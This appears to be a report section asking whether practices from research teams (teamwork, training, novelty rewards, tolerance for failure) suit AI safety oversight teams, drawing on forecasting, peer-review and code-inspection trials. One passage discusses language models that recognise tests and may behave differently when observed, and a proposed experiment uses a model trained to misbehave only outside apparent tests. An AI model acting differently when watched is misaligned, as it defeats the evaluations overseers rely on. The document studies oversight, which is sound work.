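Citations and ratings measure how much others valued a team's work. They contain almost no information about problems the team missed, which is what an overseer's employer most needs to know.

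### A team can be more accurate and more dangerous

Even a measure of correct decisions can mislead. Suppose two teams each review the 1,000 chatbot outputs from the first section, 10 of which are dangerous. A miss costs the company 1,000 and a false alarm costs 1.

| | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous outputs caught, of 10 | 8 | 4 |
| False alarms, of 990 safe outputs | 50 | 10 |
| Accuracy | 94.8% | 98.4% |
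| Total cost of errors | 2,050 | 6,010 |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 2.48 | 2.07 |

Team B is more accurate, but its errors do nearly three times as much harm. Team A makes four fewer misses and 40 more false alarms, so it is the better choice if a miss does more than ten times as much harm as a false alarm, and Team B is better below that ratio.

Team A is also better at telling dangerous outputs from safe ones. If its members demanded more evidence before flagging an output, and so raised only 10 false alarms, signal detection theory predicts that they would catch 5.6 dangerous outputs and be about 98.6% accurate. A manager who rewarded accuracy could therefore make Team A more accurate than Team B while raising the cost of Team A's errors from 2,050 to about 4,380.

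Huang and Xie met a similar problem when they tested whether their index could pick out prize-winning papers, which are extremely rare. Instead of accuracy, they used the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen prize-winning paper scores higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one. For the two teams, AUC would be the probability that a dangerous output looks more dangerous to the team than a safe one does. In the standard model, that is about 96% for Team A and 93% for Team B. But AUC doesn't depend on the flagging threshold, so an employer also needs to know how many misses and false alarms each team makes at its actual threshold.

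### Why a mechanism may not transfer

Features that help research teams by increasing effort or pooling knowledge may do little for oversight, because the two kinds of work differ in at least five ways.

A scientist who works harder usually has something to show for it, such as a new measurement. Dangerous cases are rare, so a reviewer may read 100 outputs carefully and find nothing wrong. Enthusiasm that grows with visible progress may therefore fade on a safety team. Rarity also makes it more important for members to share what they know. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) cites earlier research showing that teams often fail to look for information that only one member has. A research team may miss an idea this way, but on an oversight team that member may be the only person who has seen the danger.

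Feedback on safety judgements is often late or missing. In theory, patient funding works because somebody eventually rewards success, and the Hughes institute can read five years of papers before it decides whether to renew a researcher's funding. But much of a launch adviser's success is harm that didn't happen. If her employer tolerates early failure but can't recognise later success, the scheme loses the part that motivates good work.

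Errors can also do more harm in safety judgements than in research. Suppose a research institute funds ten unrelated projects, each with a 10% chance of a breakthrough. It has a 65% chance of at least one, which could justify the money it spent on the others. Now suppose an AI company launches ten models, each with a 10% chance that reviewers missed a catastrophic flaw. The chance of at least one such miss is also 65%, but sound decisions about the other models won't make up for it. Bold methods that occasionally work brilliantly therefore suit the institute much better than the company.

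Unlike the cells a biologist studies, the people whose work a safety team evaluates may want a particular result. A product manager, for example, may pay an evaluator's salary and complain about her findings. Research usually benefits from close cooperation with whoever knows most about the subject. For a safety team, that person may have built the model and want to launch it, so working closely with them can give evaluators useful knowledge but also put them under pressure.

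Finally, an AI model may behave differently when someone tests it. In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues asked language models to distinguish records of tests from records of real use. The best model had an AUC of 0.83, while people had 0.92 and guessing would give 0.5. A model that recognises a test could change its behaviour, though it won't necessarily do so. Suppose a model does something harmful in 1% of tests that it recognises and in 10% of similar tasks in real use. If a team worked harder and ran ten times as many recognisable tests, it would only get a more precise estimate of the 1%. The team would need a different kind of test, so new ideas might help it more than extra effort.

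### Evidence from closer to oversight

No experiment has tested all of these differences together. But researchers have randomly assigned people to different ways of training or working together on forecasting, peer review and software inspection, each of which shares some features with oversight.

#### The forecasting tournament

The Good Judgment Project was a research team that competed in a forecasting tournament sponsored by a US intelligence agency. Over two years, its volunteers estimated the probability of 199 political and economic events, such as Silvio Berlusconi leaving office by a certain date. In the first year, Mellers and her colleagues randomly assigned volunteers to work alone, to work alone while seeing others' forecasts, or to join a team of up to 25 that discussed questions online. They also gave some volunteers, chosen at random, about 45 minutes of training.

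They measured accuracy with the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the forecast and what happened, so lower scores are better. If someone gives an event a 90% chance and it happens, her score is 0.1² + 0.1², or 0.02. If it doesn't happen, her score is 0.9² + 0.9², or 1.62.

| Second year | Forecasts in the first week | Forecasts in the last week |
|---|---|---|
| Alone, no training | 0.46 | 0.26 |
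| Alone, training in probability | 0.42 | 0.24 |
| Team, no training | 0.38 | 0.16 |
| Team, training in probability | 0.40 | 0.16 |
| Teams of the best forecasters | 0.25 | 0.07 |

Teams beat individuals in both years, and training helped too, though not in every period. The most accurate groups consisted of the top 2% of forecasters from the first year. Mellers and her colleagues hadn't chosen these people at random, so the groups' results reflect skill and effort as well as the benefit of working together. These forecasters updated their forecasts far more often than anyone else, averaging 7.8 predictions per question, compared with 1.6 on ordinary teams.

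Working in teams improved forecasters' resolution, which measures how well they distinguish events that will happen from those that won't. Resolution is the closest equivalent to sensitivity, so teams didn't simply become more cautious. Members shared news articles and questioned one another's reasons. *What Makes Foreign Policy Teams Tick*, a study of what forecasting teams wrote to each other, reports that more cooperative teams did better. Social loafing evidently didn't cancel these gains, perhaps because everybody could see their own score as well as the team's.

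A later reanalysis, *Rethinking the Role of Teams and Training in Geopolitical Forecasting*, estimates each person's underlying ability and reports that the benefits of teams and training shrank, disappeared or in some cases reversed after adjusting for other variables. Forecasters chose which questions to answer, so some adjustment is reasonable even after random assignment. But adjusting for something that teamwork itself changed, such as how often people updated their forecasts, can hide a real benefit. Mellers and colleagues had adjusted for updating and for the date of each person's first forecast, and still found an advantage for teams. On balance, the tournament is good evidence that teams forecast better, but weaker evidence that greater ability is the reason.

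One question asked about an event similar to the rare, sudden harms that worry safety teams. In September 2011 forecasters estimated the chance of a deadly clash involving government forces in the South or East China Sea by the end of the year. In December a Chinese fisherman killed a South Korean coast guard officer. Trained teams scored 1.44 on this question, worse than the 1.31 of untrained individuals. Steady forecasts of about 15% and 19%, respectively, would have produced these scores.

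One surprising event isn't enough to show that trained teams are worse at predicting rare events, since their lower forecast would have scored better if the event hadn't happened. The gap between 15% and 19% also might not matter for a safety decision. If a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, a reviewer should flag anything with more than about a 0.1% chance of being dangerous, which includes both. It would therefore make sense to ask a safety team for probabilities and decide separately how much risk to accept, because a team that gives only a yes or no may treat 15% as a no.

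The forecasters also had the prompt feedback that launch advisers usually lack, and nobody pressed them to predict a particular outcome.

#### Peer reviewers and planted errors

Peer reviewers read finished work and look for faults, as evaluators and auditors do. *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) reports a trial with 607 reviewers for the *BMJ*, a medical journal. Each reviewer received three papers, each with nine major errors planted in it. Reviewers found an average of 2.58 of these errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, so they missed about 70% even though the errors weren't rare.

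Some reviewers had been randomly assigned to a workshop or a self-taught course. ASAPbio, a non-profit that works on scientific publishing, summarises the results and cites an earlier report on the trial, *Effects of training on quality of peer review* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2004). Trained reviewers found more major errors than the others soon after the training, but not six months later. They were also more likely to recommend rejection.

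It's impossible to tell from those recommendations whether training improved the reviewers' judgement or just made them more likely to reject papers. Every paper contained major errors, so a reviewer who rejected everything would have looked perfect. A better test would have included sound papers and counted objections to things that weren't wrong.

Reviews of this research find small benefits at best. Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, covered ten studies and concluded that training may slightly improve the detection of errors. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* combined four trials with 616 reviewers and found no effect on the quality of their reports, though the uncertainty was large. Some reviewers in those trials received an editor's rating of their review. That rating is an opinion, while a forecaster's score depends on what happened,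 which may be one reason the reviewers gained less from feedback than forecasters did.

Making reviewers identifiable doesn't necessarily help. *The Peer Review Process* describes a 1998 trial in which Fiona Godlee and two colleagues planted eight errors in a paper. No reviewer found more than five, and those randomly asked to sign their reports found no more errors than the rest. Signing lets the author know whom to blame for a harsh review, but it gives reviewers little extra reason to look for errors, because nobody can tell from a signature which ones they missed.

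#### Software inspection

In software inspection, people read a piece of code to find defects before a company uses it. In 1997, Adam Porter and colleagues reported an experiment with professional developers who were building a commercial product. The researchers randomly varied whether each inspection team had one, two or four people, and whether one or two teams inspected each piece of code. None of these changes significantly affected how well the inspections detected defects, though some combinations made them take much longer. The reviewers came from a pool of only 11 developers, so the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit.

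Philip Johnson and Danu Tjahjono tested software inspection meetings with students in 1998. Groups that met didn't find significantly more defects than groups whose members worked separately, but they reported fewer false ones. If this holds for AI oversight, a meeting would help clear false alarms before they reach a busy launch adviser, but wouldn't replace careful individual reading. People in the meeting could also talk each other out of a real concern. That risk may be greater in AI oversight because a safety finding can delay a launch, while software inspectors have little reason to hide a defect that everyone wants fixed.

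### What is likely to carry over

The evidence is strongest for practices that researchers have tested in randomized experiments on tasks with known answers. None of the results establishes how well a practice would work at an AI company.

| Practice or feature | Prospects for safety judgements | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing information and reasons | Likely to help when everyone still gets an individual score | Forecasting teams beat individuals, though a reanalysis disputes why |
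| Short training in judgement | Likely to help a little, with refreshers | It helped forecasters over a season, but peer reviewers' gains faded |
| Grouping the best performers | Plausible where people have a measurable record | The best forecasters stayed the best, but nobody assigned them to elite teams at random |
| Tolerance for failure | May reverse | In research a failure is often a weak paper; in oversight it can be a miss |
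| Rewards for novelty | May reverse | Familiar dangers still need checking |
| Small teams, flat structure, collective intelligence, expert leaders | Untested | The studies didn't measure misses and false alarms |

Tolerance for failure could help or harm safety work, depending on the kind of failure. A red teamer may need the freedom to spend a month on a new attack that might not work in order to find a danger nobody has thought of. If the attack fails, she has lost some time. But a reviewer fails at her main task if she approves a dangerous output because the company celebrates risk-taking.

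Rewarding novelty can also pull people away from their job. Suppose an evaluator has ten days before a launch and knows that an old jailbreak worked on the previous model. Repeating it will earn her no credit for originality, but it may be the most important test she runs. In Walter's red-teaming experiments, people who earned a novelty bonus found less harmful material, and it was no more novel. Rewarding novelty makes more sense for researchers who design new evaluations, because a duplicate of an existing test adds little.

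The effects of a flat team structure are harder to predict. More people might suggest what to test, and a junior evaluator might find it easier to object. But people can put in less effort when they share responsibility (social loafing). All members could share the planning while one named person makes the decision, though research on scientific papers can't show how well that would work.

### An experiment that would settle it

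To test directly whether findings about research teams hold for safety judgements, researchers would need to randomly assign safety teams to different conditions and count their errors. For example, half the teams could have a single leader and half could be flat. Within each group, half the teams could have a manager who discusses misses without penalty, while the other half could lose part of a bonus for each miss. With 84 teams of three people, 42 would work under each team structure and 42 under each way of handling misses.

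Every team would read the same 1,000 realistic outputs, with 10 known dangers hidden among them. The researchers could use real failures that users reported after a product's release, including a few kinds held back from training. Independent experts would also have to read the supposedly safe outputs that teams flagged, because some of those flags might be correct.

The number of teams needed depends on how rare dangerous outputs are. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between catch rates of 70% and 80%, the researchers need about 290 dangerous outputs under each version, or 29 teams with 10 each. That rises to about 42 teams if team membership accounts for about 5% of the variation in catches. Making half of all outputs dangerous would require far less reading, but reviewers would then expect danger often, and the experiment would no longer test how people search for rare problems.

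If one person reads each output and takes a minute to do so, the 84 teams would need about 1,400 hours in total. A company that already pays contractors to rate outputs could afford that. Reading agents' logs at half an hour each would take 42,000 hours, so researchers might have to start with short outputs.

The researchers should score misses and false alarms separately, to see whether a feature of the team improved its sensitivity or only lowered its threshold for flagging. Before the experiment, they should also decide how much weight to give each type of error, so that they can't later choose weights that favour one kind of team.

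To test the mechanism as well, each member would record a private judgement before any discussion. If one member privately marks an output as dangerous and the team still approves it, the team has failed to use what it knew, and better training in spotting danger wouldn't fix that. If no member marks the output, making it easier to speak up wouldn't help. Recording a private judgement might itself make people more careful, so some teams should work without this step.

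Two additions would bring the experiment closer to an AI company's conditions. For some teams, a product manager with her own bonus at stake could argue for approval. Researchers could then see whether a feature that helps in a calm setting still helps under pressure. Other teams could test a model trained to misbehave only when a task doesn't look like a test. Researchers would record whether each of these teams found the hidden behaviour and whether it wrongly accused an otherwise similar model without it.

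The experiment should also run for months, since people may be more alert in their first week and may not yet believe their manager's promises about mistakes. Even then, we would learn more about output reviewers and evaluators than about launch advisers, who make a few large decisions under conditions that nobody can repeat 84 times.
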